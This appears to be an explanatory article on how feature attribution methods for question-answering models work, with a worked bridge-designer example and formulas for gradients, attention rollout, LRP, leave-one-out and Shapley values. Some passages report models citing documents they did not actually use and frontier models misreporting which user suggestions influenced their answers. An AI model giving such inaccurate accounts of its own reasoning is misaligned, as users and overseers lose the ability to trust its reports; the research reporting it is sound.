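# Evaluating feature attribution methods for question-answering models against attention and perturbation baselines

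## What it means to attribute an answer to its input

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring the parts of its input. In question answering, the input is a question and a passage, and the output is an answer. An attribution method scores each word or sentence of the input by how much it contributed to the answer. The list of scores is the attribution, and the scored parts are its sources. People use attributions to check whether an answer is based on the text they supplied, or to find the sentence that led the model to a wrong answer.

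Dozens of attribution methods exist, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that two methods applied to the same prediction frequently rank the features differently. A common first step in deciding which method to believe is to compare a new method with something simpler, such as the model's attention weights or the effect of deleting parts of the input.

### An example

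Suppose a model receives the question "In which city was the designer of the Salginatobel Bridge born?" together with this passage:

1. The Salginatobel Bridge crosses an alpine ravine near Schiers, Switzerland.
2. The engineer Robert Maillart designed the Salginatobel Bridge.
3. Maillart was born in Bern in 1872.
4. Maillart studied structural engineering in Zurich.
5. The bridge opened in 1930.

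The model answers "Bern". A person who knew nothing about the bridge would need sentence 2 for the designer's name and sentence 3 for the birthplace.

Every attribution explains one number, the target score. Here let it be the log-probability of "Bern", that is, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. One simple way to score a sentence is to delete it, run the model again and note how far the target score falls. The result is the sentence's leave-one-out score. With invented figures, and a probability of 0.90 for "Bern" when the whole passage is present, the attribution might look like this:

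| Sentence removed | Probability of "Bern" | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (location) | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 2 (designer) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 3 (birthplace) | 0.05 | 2.89 |
| 4 (studies in Zurich) | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 5 (opening) | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Removing sentence 3 makes the answer eighteen times less likely. Sentence 4 has a negative score because removing it takes away a rival city and makes "Bern" slightly more probable. Sentence 2's score of 0.69 is odd because it is about a quarter of sentence 3's, although the argument needs both sentences equally. Either the method undervalued sentence 2 or the model relied on it less, and the table doesn't show which.

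### Kinds of question-answering model

What counts as the target score and as a source depends on how the model answers.

Some models can answer only by selecting a stretch of the passage, called a span. *BERT* (2018), which introduced a language model of that name, describes the usual way to do this. The model gives every token (a word or a piece of one) one score as the start of the answer and another as its end. For each candidate span, it adds the start score of the first token to the end score of the last, and it returns the span with the highest sum. That sum is a natural target score. The sources are the tokens of the question and the passage, which the model processes as one sequence.

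A multiple-choice model scores each option and picks the one with the highest score. *ABLE* (2026), which uses attributions to compare language models, takes the total log-probability of an option's tokens given the question as the target score and the question's tokens as the sources. Each option has its own target score, so a single question yields several attributions. If the bridge question came with options, the word "born" could count in favour of "Bern" and against "Zurich".

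For a model that answers questions about an image, the target is still the score of the answer, but the sources are pixels or larger regions. The attribution is then a saliency map, a grid the size of the image with one contribution per pixel. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of vision-language models, treats each of two whole inputs as a single, much coarser source. It compares answers instead of using a numerical target, and an input gets credit if the model gives the same answer with that input alone as with both. Under this rule, neither input gets credit for an answer that needs both, which is another form of the bridge problem.

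Chat assistants generate their answers word by word, often from documents that a search step has fetched. For this case Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, let a source be any part of the supplied text, from a document down to a word, and mostly use sentences. Their target is the probability of the response that the model actually gave. On the log scale it is a sum over the response's tokens:

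log p(R | C, Q) = Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

where C is the supplied text, Q the question and r₁, r₂, … the tokens of the response R. After deleting a sentence from C, one does not let the model write a fresh answer. One keeps the original words and recomputes how probable they are. The same scheme works for a single statement inside a long response. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) applies a close relative of it to language models that copy an entity or whole sentences out of the text, using the relative change in log-probability when the attributed text is gone.

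Generated answers complicate attribution because each word the model writes becomes input for the next. Suppose the model writes "The designer, Robert Maillart, was born in Bern." When it generates "Bern", the name Maillart is already in its output. An attribution for "Bern" may give the generated name a high score and sentence 2 a low one, although the name may have come from sentence 2. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured this effect on 120 questions from a public dataset. When the target was the next token and all preceding text could receive credit, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of reading such scores as an account of what the prompt contributed. Avoiding this mistake requires stating the target score, what stays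 fixed, and which parts of the input can receive a score.

### Three families and two baselines

Most methods compared on question answering belong to one of three families. Gradient methods calculate how a very small change in each token's numerical representation would change the target score. Attention methods use the weights that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, gives to other tokens as it processes the text. Perturbation methods change the input, usually by removing or masking sources, and run the model again. The simplest is leave-one-out. Much of the interest in attention comes from the computation it saves. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) point out in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that the model already produces the weights when it generates the answer, whereas every ablation (a removal followed by a rerun) needs another pass through the model.

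Researchers use "baseline" for two unrelated things. In an evaluation, it means a simpler method that a new one ought to beat. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, for example, use leave-one-out, averaged attention weights and gradient size as baselines for ContextCite. When researchers describe a method, "baseline" often means an uninformative input from which the method measures contributions. Sarpong and Commey list common choices, including a vector of zeros, the average of the data and a blurred copy of the image. "Reference input" is a safer name for these, because running a gradient method "with a zero baseline" doesn't mean that it has been compared with another method.

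### Causing an answer and supporting it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of attributing an answer to a source. A corroborative attribution identifies sources that support the answer, for instance because the answer follows logically from them. The same sources would support the same answer if a different model had given it. A contributive attribution identifies sources that influenced this model's output. The paper defines the term for training data, where the test is what a model trained without a given document would have produced. An appendix extends it to text in the prompt, where the test is what the model would have answered without the source.

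Corroborative and contributive methods differ most visibly when the answer is wrong. Suppose the model misreads sentence 4 and answers "Zurich". Nothing in the passage supports that answer, so a corroborative method has nothing to return. A contributive method should return sentence 4, which is what someone debugging the model wants to know.

Even when an answer is correct, a model may cite a document that it did not use to produce the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document stating that it is Berlin. The model may take the answer from the document, or it may answer from memory and then cite the document because it agrees. The output is the same in both cases, so checking that the document supports the answer does not show whether the model used it.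 In the paper's experiments, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact in this way.

The attribution methods compared on question answering aim at the contributive kind, and they can be judged on faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model relied on, and plausibility is how well it matches what people regard as the evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers keep confusing the two. They imagine an explanation system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because they would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would not show how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it futile to ask whether or not a method is faithful,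 since every explanation simplifies and a counter-example can always be found. They find it more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task.

In the bridge example, an attribution that gives sentences 2 and 3 equally high scores is very plausible. But if the model relied on sentence 3 alone, that attribution is unfaithful. A faithful attribution would give all the weight to sentence 3, and most people would find it incomplete.

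### Why no answer key exists

The model could have relied on sentence 3 alone. The passage mentions only one birthplace, so a model that has learned the shortcut of matching "in which city … born" with "was born in" can answer without working out who designed anything. The model could also have seen Maillart's biography in training and answered from memory, combined the two sentences as a careful reader would, or done some of each. All of these produce "Bern", so nobody can tell from the answer how the model reached it.

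Human judgment cannot establish what a model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to say what it relied on would not need the explanation. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe how a model may reach the same conclusion as a person using different evidence. Their example is a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that stamps its images with the time. Because the stamp is correlated with cancer, the detector may learn to look for it. A doctor who marked the tumour as the correct attribution would then be wrong. Annotators do not know to mark such hidden cues, which are the ones people most want an attribution to expose.

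The leave-one-out table records how the model behaves when a sentence is missing, and many researchers define influence that way. Although the table comes from the model itself, it is not an answer key, because behaviour on an altered passage doesn't show what happened on the original one. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that a score near zero can mean either that the sentence is irrelevant or that the model has the same fact in memory and falls back on it once the sentence is gone.

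Asking the model what it relied on currently works no better. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven frontier models questions with a user's suggested answer and instructed them to state at the end what they had relied on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it when it was present but gave that answer at most once in four tries without it. Nine of the eleven models acknowledged only 1–31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also claimed to have relied on 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Training on examples labelled by the same removal test made the reports of four smaller open models much more accurate. Those reports have the same limits as the test, which, as the paper states, measures whether the answer depends on the suggestion, not what the model relies on internally.

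Looking inside the model offers a partial exception. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built prompts in which the answer could come from only one source. If the model could already recall a name, they deleted it from the passage so that the answer had to come from memory; if it could not, they left the name in. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal states then distinguished recall from reading with a score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the internal states differ between the two cases. The classifiers do not provide a full answer key, however, because they do not identify which sentence of the passage mattered. The bridge question is also harder than the training cases, since memory and passage may both supply "Bern".

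Researchers therefore rely on five kinds of indirect evidence. They check whether a method agrees with attention weights or leave-one-out scores. They remove the sources that the method ranks highest and see how far the target score falls. They compare its ranking with evidence that people marked. They plant a cue in the data and train the model so that it has to use it, which gives them a known correct attribution. And they test whether the method's scores help predict what the model will do next.

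## How gradient, attention and perturbation scores are computed

Attribution methods calculate different things from the model, the input and the target score, and this determines how long an attribution takes and who can compute it. The amount of computation is counted in passes through the model. A forward pass runs the model once on a text and produces a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. A backward pass goes back through the same calculation from output to input and produces derivatives. It takes roughly twice as much computing as a forward pass and requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training.

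### Gradient norm and gradient times input

A gradient measures how fast the target score changes when the input changes slightly. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The gradient is computed over these numbers because words themselves cannot be changed by small amounts. One forward pass and one backward pass give the derivative of the target score with respect to every number in every embedding. A rule then combines each token's derivatives into one score.

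Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, describe the two common rules. Write xⱼ for the j-th number in a token's embedding and gⱼ for the derivative with respect to it:

gradient norm = Σⱼ |gⱼ| (or Σⱼ gⱼ²)

gradient times input = Σⱼ gⱼxⱼ

The norm measures how sensitive the answer is to a token, in whichever direction. Gradient times input estimates how much the token contributes. In a linear model the estimate is exact, because each feature adds its coefficient times its value. The choice of rule can reverse a ranking, as three tokens with invented two-number embeddings show:

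| Token | Gradient | Embedding | Gradient norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "born" | (3, −1) | (1, 3) | 4 | 0 |
| "Zurich" | (−2, −1) | (1, 1) | 3 | −3 |
| "Maillart" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The gradient norm ranks "born" first and "Maillart" last. Gradient times input ranks "Maillart" first, gives "born" a score of zero because its two coordinates cancel, and gives "Zurich" a negative score, which counts it against the answer. A norm can't count a token against the answer because it is never negative. The two versions of the norm can also rank tokens differently. A token with gradient (3, 0) scores higher than one with gradient (2, 2) by sum of squares (9 versus 8) but lower by sum of absolute values (3 versus 4).

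One way to score a sentence is to add up the scores of its tokens, but this favours long sentences. A sentence of twenty tokens scoring 0.1 each gets 2.0, while one of five tokens scoring 0.3 each gets 1.5, even though the shorter sentence has the higher average.

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a function that equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so it attributes none of the rise to x. The gradient of an answer's log-probability similarly shrinks as the answer's probability p approaches 1, because it contains the factor 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p = 0.9 and 0.001 when p = 0.999. For this reason, many researchers use the logit as the target score for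 gradient methods.

Gradients in deep networks are also noisy. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages them over several slightly altered copies of the input, which requires one backward pass per copy. Arras and colleagues left it out of their comparison, partly because, without a known correct attribution, there is no criterion for choosing the number and type of alterations.

### Integrated Gradients

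Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to get past flat regions. The method starts from a reference input x′ that carries no information, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and collects gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the target score, i indexes the numbers in the embeddings, and α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the real input. In practice, one averages the gradient at evenly spaced points along the path and multiplies by the distance travelled. For the function that flattens at 1, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which equals the function's full rise.

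The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If "Bern" has probability 0.90 given the real input and 0.01 given the reference input, the scores of all tokens add up to ln 90, or about 4.50. The sum can therefore be used to check the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the approximation within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

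Choosing a reference input takes more thought for text than for images, where a black picture is an obvious choice. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings. No token has such an embedding, but they observe that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a zero vector represents the extreme case of an unimportant word.

Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, use real text as the reference instead. They study models that answer multiple-choice medical questions, and their target score measures the model's uncertainty about its chosen option. They average over many references, each a different exam question with its options. For one model, they drew 512 samples from 256 such prompts. The method subtracts embeddings position by position, so they have to cut or pad every reference prompt to the length of the real one. They show that this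 can change the reference's own score, in which case the attribution accurately explains the difference from the altered reference, not from the original. The points between the reference and the real prompt are also artificial, since a vector halfway between two words need not represent any word.

Integrated Gradients also yields one number per embedding coordinate, so these numbers must again be combined by sum or norm. Achara and colleagues rank tokens by the norm of their contributions and use the signed sum to check the total, since the norms do not add up to anything meaningful. The check is worth making even when only the ranking matters, because they found cases in which the ranking was stable but the underlying values were inaccurate.

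### Attention weights and rollout

Attention is the step in which a transformer moves information between tokens. In each layer, every position produces a query vector q, and each position it can draw on supplies a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The attention weight on position i is

λᵢ = softmax(q · kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. If three tokens have the scaled products 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output of the step is Σᵢ λᵢvᵢ, a mixture of the value vectors in those proportions.

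Attention attribution scores each input token by the attention weight it receives from the position where the model predicts the answer. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 lists of weights for every token it generates. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, use the last layer alone as one of their baselines. Another common choice is to average over all heads and layers, which treats every head as equally relevant to the answer.

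Both versions assume that the vector at a token's position still represents that token. This is true at the bottom of the network, but each layer mixes in information from other positions. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. In the examples they plotted, the attention weights above the third layer were almost uniform, so they revealed little about which words mattered.

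Their method, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. It first averages the heads in each layer to get a table W, with one row for each position and one column for each position it draws on. A transformer layer also adds its output to the vector that was already there, so part of each position's information simply stays in place. Rollout represents this by giving half the weight to the position itself, and then multiplies the tables of successive layers:

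A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

rollout(l) = A(l) × rollout(l − 1)

where I is the identity matrix, l the number of the layer, and rollout(1) = A(1). *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains the product as a sum over paths: multiply the weights along each path from an input token to the final position, then add up the paths.

Take a text of two tokens, a and b, and a model with two layers. In the upper layer, position a puts 0.8 of its attention on b, which becomes 0.4 after the correction, with 0.6 for itself. In the lower layer, suppose the corrected weights on token b are 0.4 from position a and 0.7 from position b. Information from token b can then reach the top of position a in two ways:

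- through position a in the lower layer: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- through position b in the lower layer: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28

Rollout gives token b a score of 0.52, where the upper layer alone would give it 0.8.

Abnar and Zuidema developed attention rollout for models in which every position can attend to every other. In a chat model, each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the first tokens of the prompt lie on more paths than the rest and receive more weight for that reason alone. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this before using rollout on such models.

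Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, the part of each layer that processes positions separately. It is also not specific to an answer. When the model picks "Bern", the attention weights are the same whether one asks why it chose "Bern" or why it rejected "Zurich". The weights are also never negative, so they cannot show that a sentence counts against the answer. Several methods make attention answer-specific by combining it with gradients. One of these, Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM, multiplies a token's attention-based weight by its value vector and by the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to the attention output, then sets negative results to zero. This requires an extra backward pass.

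### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the answer, but it divides up the score itself instead of measuring sensitivity. It begins with the answer's logit as a quantity of "relevance" at the output. Each neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of lower neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to upper neuron j, and zⱼ is the total input to neuron j. Suppose neuron j received 8, 3 and −1, a total of 10, and has a relevance of 5. It passes down 4, 1.5 and −0.5. Total relevance stays the same at each layer, so the scores at the embeddings should add up to the logit. A token's score is the sum of the relevance scores of its embedding's coordinates.

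The proportional rule covers layers that only multiply by fixed weights and add. Attention is harder because it multiplies the attention weights by the value vectors, and both depend on the input. An earlier adaptation, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all relevance to the value vectors. A token's score therefore reflects the content it supplied, but not the match between query and key that determined how heavily that content was weighted.

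Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide the relevance instead. Wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities, each receives half. Relevance that reaches the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax, for which they derive the rule

Rᵢ(in) = xᵢ (Rᵢ(out) − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ(out))

where xᵢ is an input of the softmax and sᵢ the corresponding output. The rule deliberately loses some relevance. A softmax over N inputs that are all zero still outputs 1/N for each, so part of its output does not come from the input, and the rule leaves that part unassigned. Transformers also contain normalization layers, which divide a vector by its own size. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes relevance through unchanged.

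*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that LRP methods for transformers had left out positional encoding, the component that encodes each token's position, and that this omission also breaks the conservation of relevance.

AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass. Arras and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to gradient times input on a slightly altered model. The altered model treats half of every product as a constant, which leaves its output unchanged but halves the gradients. On two models, their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software. The low compute requirement matters for long inputs. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AttnLRP on records of AI agents at work, which averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

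Relevance propagation requires the model's weights and a set of rules written into the code for each type of model. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) note in *Always Keep Your Promises* that the standard AttnLRP software needs a modified copy of every architecture it supports. They instead wrote rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, which covered 99.92% of the steps in 15 different models.

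A more fundamental objection is that the scores depend on how the programmer arranged the calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the halving rule gives 12 to the factor 4 and 12 to the bracket, which is split into 6 each for the factors 2 and 3. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the factor 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each, even though the function and its gradients are the same.

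You and colleagues then built two small image classifiers that computed the same function with the multiplications grouped differently. The classifiers' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, while their Integrated Gradients scores matched perfectly. A standard transformer has a softmax between the multiplications that prevents direct regrouping, but these classifiers had none. The experiment therefore shows a weakness of the rule but not how much it distorts attributions for real language models.

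### Leave-one-out, and what it means to remove a source

Perturbation methods need no view of the model's interior. With f for the target score, the leave-one-out score of source i is:

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

If the answer has probability 0.8 with a sentence and 0.2 without it, the score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = ln 4, about 1.39. The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a fall from 0.08 to 0.02 also scores 1.39. With plain probability as the target score, the two cases would score 0.60 and 0.06. The log scale therefore gives weight to sentences that greatly change an answer's relative probability, even if the answer is unlikely with or without them.

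Perturbation scores depend on how text is removed. Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves readable text, but deleting a single word often does not. For example, deleting "Bern" from sentence 3 of the bridge passage leaves "Maillart was born in in 1872" and shifts every later token one position earlier.

Masking a token leaves the other tokens in their positions. You et al. do this with the attention mask, a setting that stops the model from drawing on a given position. Others replace the token's embedding with zeros or, like Abnar and Zuidema, replace the token with a symbol for an unknown word. The attention mask removes the position as a source of information altogether, whereas the symbol still indicates that a word was there.

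Replacing a source with other text keeps the passage natural. Huang and Chan describe ReAGent, a method that uses a second language model to write the replacements, which requires extra computing. But a replacement also adds new information. If someone deletes sentence 3, the model may still answer "Bern" from memory. If someone changes the sentence to "Maillart was born in Basel in 1872", the passage now supports "Basel", and the probability of "Bern" may fall much further. The difference between those two scores doesn't reflect how the model used the original sentence.

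Sarpong and Commey distinguish three formal definitions of an absent feature. One can set the feature to a fixed reference value, average the model's output over values drawn from some distribution, or average only over values that fit the features still present. For the bridge passage, the last definition would mean filling the gap in "Maillart was born in … in 1872" only with text that plausibly belongs there. This avoids absurd inputs but requires a good model of the data. The two averages agree when features are independent, but words in a sentence are not. The three definitions also differ in how far the resulting inputs are from the kind of text the model was trained on.

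### Linear surrogates and Shapley values

Leave-one-out tries each source once, with all the others present. A broader test removes sources in many combinations. In the bridge example, leave sentences 1, 4 and 5 in place and vary the other two. The first three probabilities below come from the earlier example, and the fourth is a further invented figure:

| Sentences kept | Probability of "Bern" | Log-probability |
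|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| 3 only | 0.45 | −0.80 |
| 2 only | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| neither | 0.03 | −3.51 |

A linear surrogate is a simple model that approximates these results. It predicts the target score as b + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃, where each z is 1 if the sentence is present and 0 if absent. Ordinary least squares gives w₂ = 0.60 and w₃ = 2.80, which are the attribution scores. They are lower than the leave-one-out scores of 0.69 and 2.89 because each sentence helps less when the other is missing. No linear model can represent that dependence, so this one misses each of the four log-probabilities by about 0.05.

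With many sources one cannot try every combination, so one draws a random sample of ablations and fits the surrogate to those. ContextCite works in this way. The best-known method of the kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* for classifiers of any type. LIME adds two things to plain regression. It gives more weight to ablations that stay close to the original input, and it limits the surrogate to a small number of non-zero coefficients:

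minimize Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² over linear models g with at most K non-zero weights

where z runs over the ablated inputs and π(z) falls as z gets further from the original. The limit K keeps the explanation short, but it also means that a score of zero may only say that a source did not make the list.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) names two drawbacks of LIME. Its linear approximation can be very different from the network, and a new approximation must be fitted for each input. Sundararajan and colleagues object that if the sampled ablations all lie in a region where the output is flat, LIME finds no important features, just as a plain gradient would there.

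Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Put the sources into the text one at a time in some order and record how much each one raises the target score when it arrives. A source's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of sources that does not contain i, n is the number of sources, and v(S) is the target score when only the sources in S are present. Sentence 2 raises the score by 0.51 when added before sentence 3 and by 0.69 when added after it, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.60. Sentence 3 has a value of 2.80. The two values sum to 3.40, the difference between the score with both sentences and the score with neither. With only two sources, the Shapley values equal the coefficients of the unweighted surrogate,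 but with more sources the two generally differ. In the product 2 × 3 × 4, where a missing factor counts as zero, each factor has a Shapley value of 8, because the last factor added raises the product from 0 to 24 and each factor is last in a third of the orders.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional source, so exact Shapley values are feasible only for short lists. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists a range of approximations. Some sample combinations at random, and others exploit the structure of a particular type of model. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a linear surrogate produces Shapley values if one weights the ablations correctly. In their method, KernelSHAP, a combination of s out of n sources has the weight

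(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of combinations of that size. With five sentences, a combination of one or four has weight 0.2 and a combination of two or three has weight 0.067. Ablations that remove almost nothing or almost everything therefore count most, whereas LIME favours only those that remove little. Lundberg and Lee found that the regression reaches a given accuracy with fewer runs than estimating each value separately.

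### What each method costs

The differences in compute become large for long inputs. The table gives the number of passes needed to score the 20 sentences of a 1,000-token passage for one answer.

| Method | Passes through the model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Raw or averaged attention, rollout | 1 forward | Attention weights |
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Model weights |
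| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Model weights and adapted code |
| Integrated Gradients | 20–300 forward and backward | Model weights |
| Leave-one-out by sentence | 21 forward | Log-probabilities |
| Leave-one-out by token | 1,001 forward | Log-probabilities |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | As many forward as one chooses | Log-probabilities |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 forward | Log-probabilities |

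Attention and gradient methods score every token at once, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of sources. Achtibat and colleagues ran KernelSHAP, a perturbation method, on an image model but left it out for their language models because it required too much computation. Perturbation uses less memory than gradient methods, since a backward pass must store or recompute intermediate results from the forward pass. Its runs are also independent, so several machines can share them.

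"Log-probabilities" here means the probability of the original answer, even after an ablation. A service that reports probabilities only for the text its model generates does not provide this. Someone who has only the text can ask the question many times and count how often the original answer appears. This works for large effects, such as a difference between probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, where twenty tries each would give about 16 and 4 matching answers. But detecting the effect of sentence 1 in the bridge passage, which moves the probability from 0.90 to 0.88, would take about 2,000 tries with the sentence and 2,000 without it.

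### Answers of more than one token

When an answer has several tokens, the target score is the sum of their log-probabilities. For example, the answer to "Who designed the bridge?" might be "Robert Maillart", with each name as one token. If removing sentence 2 lowers the probability of "Robert" from 0.80 to 0.20, and that of "Maillart" given "Robert" from 0.99 to only 0.95, the sentence's leave-one-out score is 1.39 + 0.04 = 1.43, with nearly all of it coming from the first token.

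Leave-one-out, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same result whether one explains each answer token separately and adds the attributions, or explains the summed token scores directly. The gradient norm can give different results. If one answer token has a derivative of 2 and another has −2, adding first gives 0 and taking norms first gives 4. Attention has no target score to add up, so researchers usually average the weights over the positions that predict the answer. Some also divide a summed score by the length of the answer, which doesn't change the ranking of sources for that answer but does affect comparisons between short and long answers.

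Only a few tokens in a long response may be of interest. Tan and colleagues explain just one, the first token at which a response goes wrong. Their target score is that token's logit minus the logit of a better alternative. For the bridge question, this could be "Zurich" minus "Bern", and a high score for a source would mean that it raised the logit of the wrong city relative to that of the right one. They accepted an alternative only if the response recovered after the substitution. With this and their other conditions, they found usable token pairs for 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

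Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object to adding up token scores at all when the response contains intermediate steps. The usual procedure keeps the scores of the prompt's tokens and discards the scores of the words the model wrote. When the model names Maillart before it writes "Bern", the total therefore omits the influence that sentence 2 had on "Bern" through that name.

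Walker and Ewetz keep the indirect influence of sentences on the answer by computing an attribution for every generated token and passing scores back through earlier generated tokens, much as attention rollout does between layers. Suppose the attribution for "Bern" assigns 0.7 to the generated name, 0.2 to sentence 3 and 0.1 to sentence 2, and the attribution for the name assigns 0.9 to sentence 2 and 0.1 to sentence 1. Sentence 2 then receives 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73, sentence 3 keeps 0.2, and sentence 1 gets 0.07. With direct influence alone, sentence 3 would rank first. To keep the totals stable, the method sets negative scores to zero before passing scores back, so it cannot show that a sentence counted against the answer.

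## Why methods can disagree without either being wrong

Two attribution methods can rank the same sentences differently without either being mistaken. An example with only two sentences shows this, and it is small enough to work out every score by hand.

### When either sentence is enough, and when both are needed

Let x and y stand for two sentences of a passage, with the value 1 if the sentence is present and 0 if it is absent. The target score is 1 if the model gives its answer and 0 if it does not. In the OR case, either sentence is enough for the answer. In the AND case the model needs both, as when one sentence names the designer of a bridge and the other gives his birthplace. Gradient methods also need values between 0 and 1, so take two smooth functions that have the right values for all four combinations:

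OR: f(x, y) = x + y − xy

AND: f(x, y) = xy

Both functions equal 1 for the full passage, where x = y = 1. Both also treat the two sentences alike, so x and y always receive the same score:

| Method | Score of each sentence in OR | Score of each sentence in AND |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient at the full input | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 1/2 | 1/2 |
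| Linear surrogate, all ablations equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When x and y are both present, the target score is 1 in both OR and AND. Removing x from OR leaves the score at 1 because y is still present, so the leave-one-out score of x is 1 − 1 = 0. Removing x from AND lowers the score to 0, so the leave-one-out score of x is 1 − 0 = 1. The derivative with respect to x is 1 − y in OR and y in AND. At y = 1, these are 0 and 1, the same as the leave-one-out scores.

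In OR, x raises the score by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second. In AND, it raises the score by 0 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, so it is 1/2 in both cases. Integrated Gradients raises x and y together from 0 to 1, so at the point α both equal α. The gradient with respect to x is then 1 − α in OR and α in AND, and both integrate to 1/2. For the surrogate, when all four combinations count equally, the least-squares coefficient of x is the average target score with x present minus the average with x absent, which is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 in OR and 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 in AND.

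All five calculations are correct and explain the same function, but they measure different things. A score of 1/2 for x doesn't show whether the answer would survive without x, because x gets that score both in OR, where the answer survives, and in AND, where it doesn't. Leave-one-out scores do show this, but they can't be used to divide up the credit, because they add up to 0 in OR and 2 in AND even though the target score rises by 1 in both.

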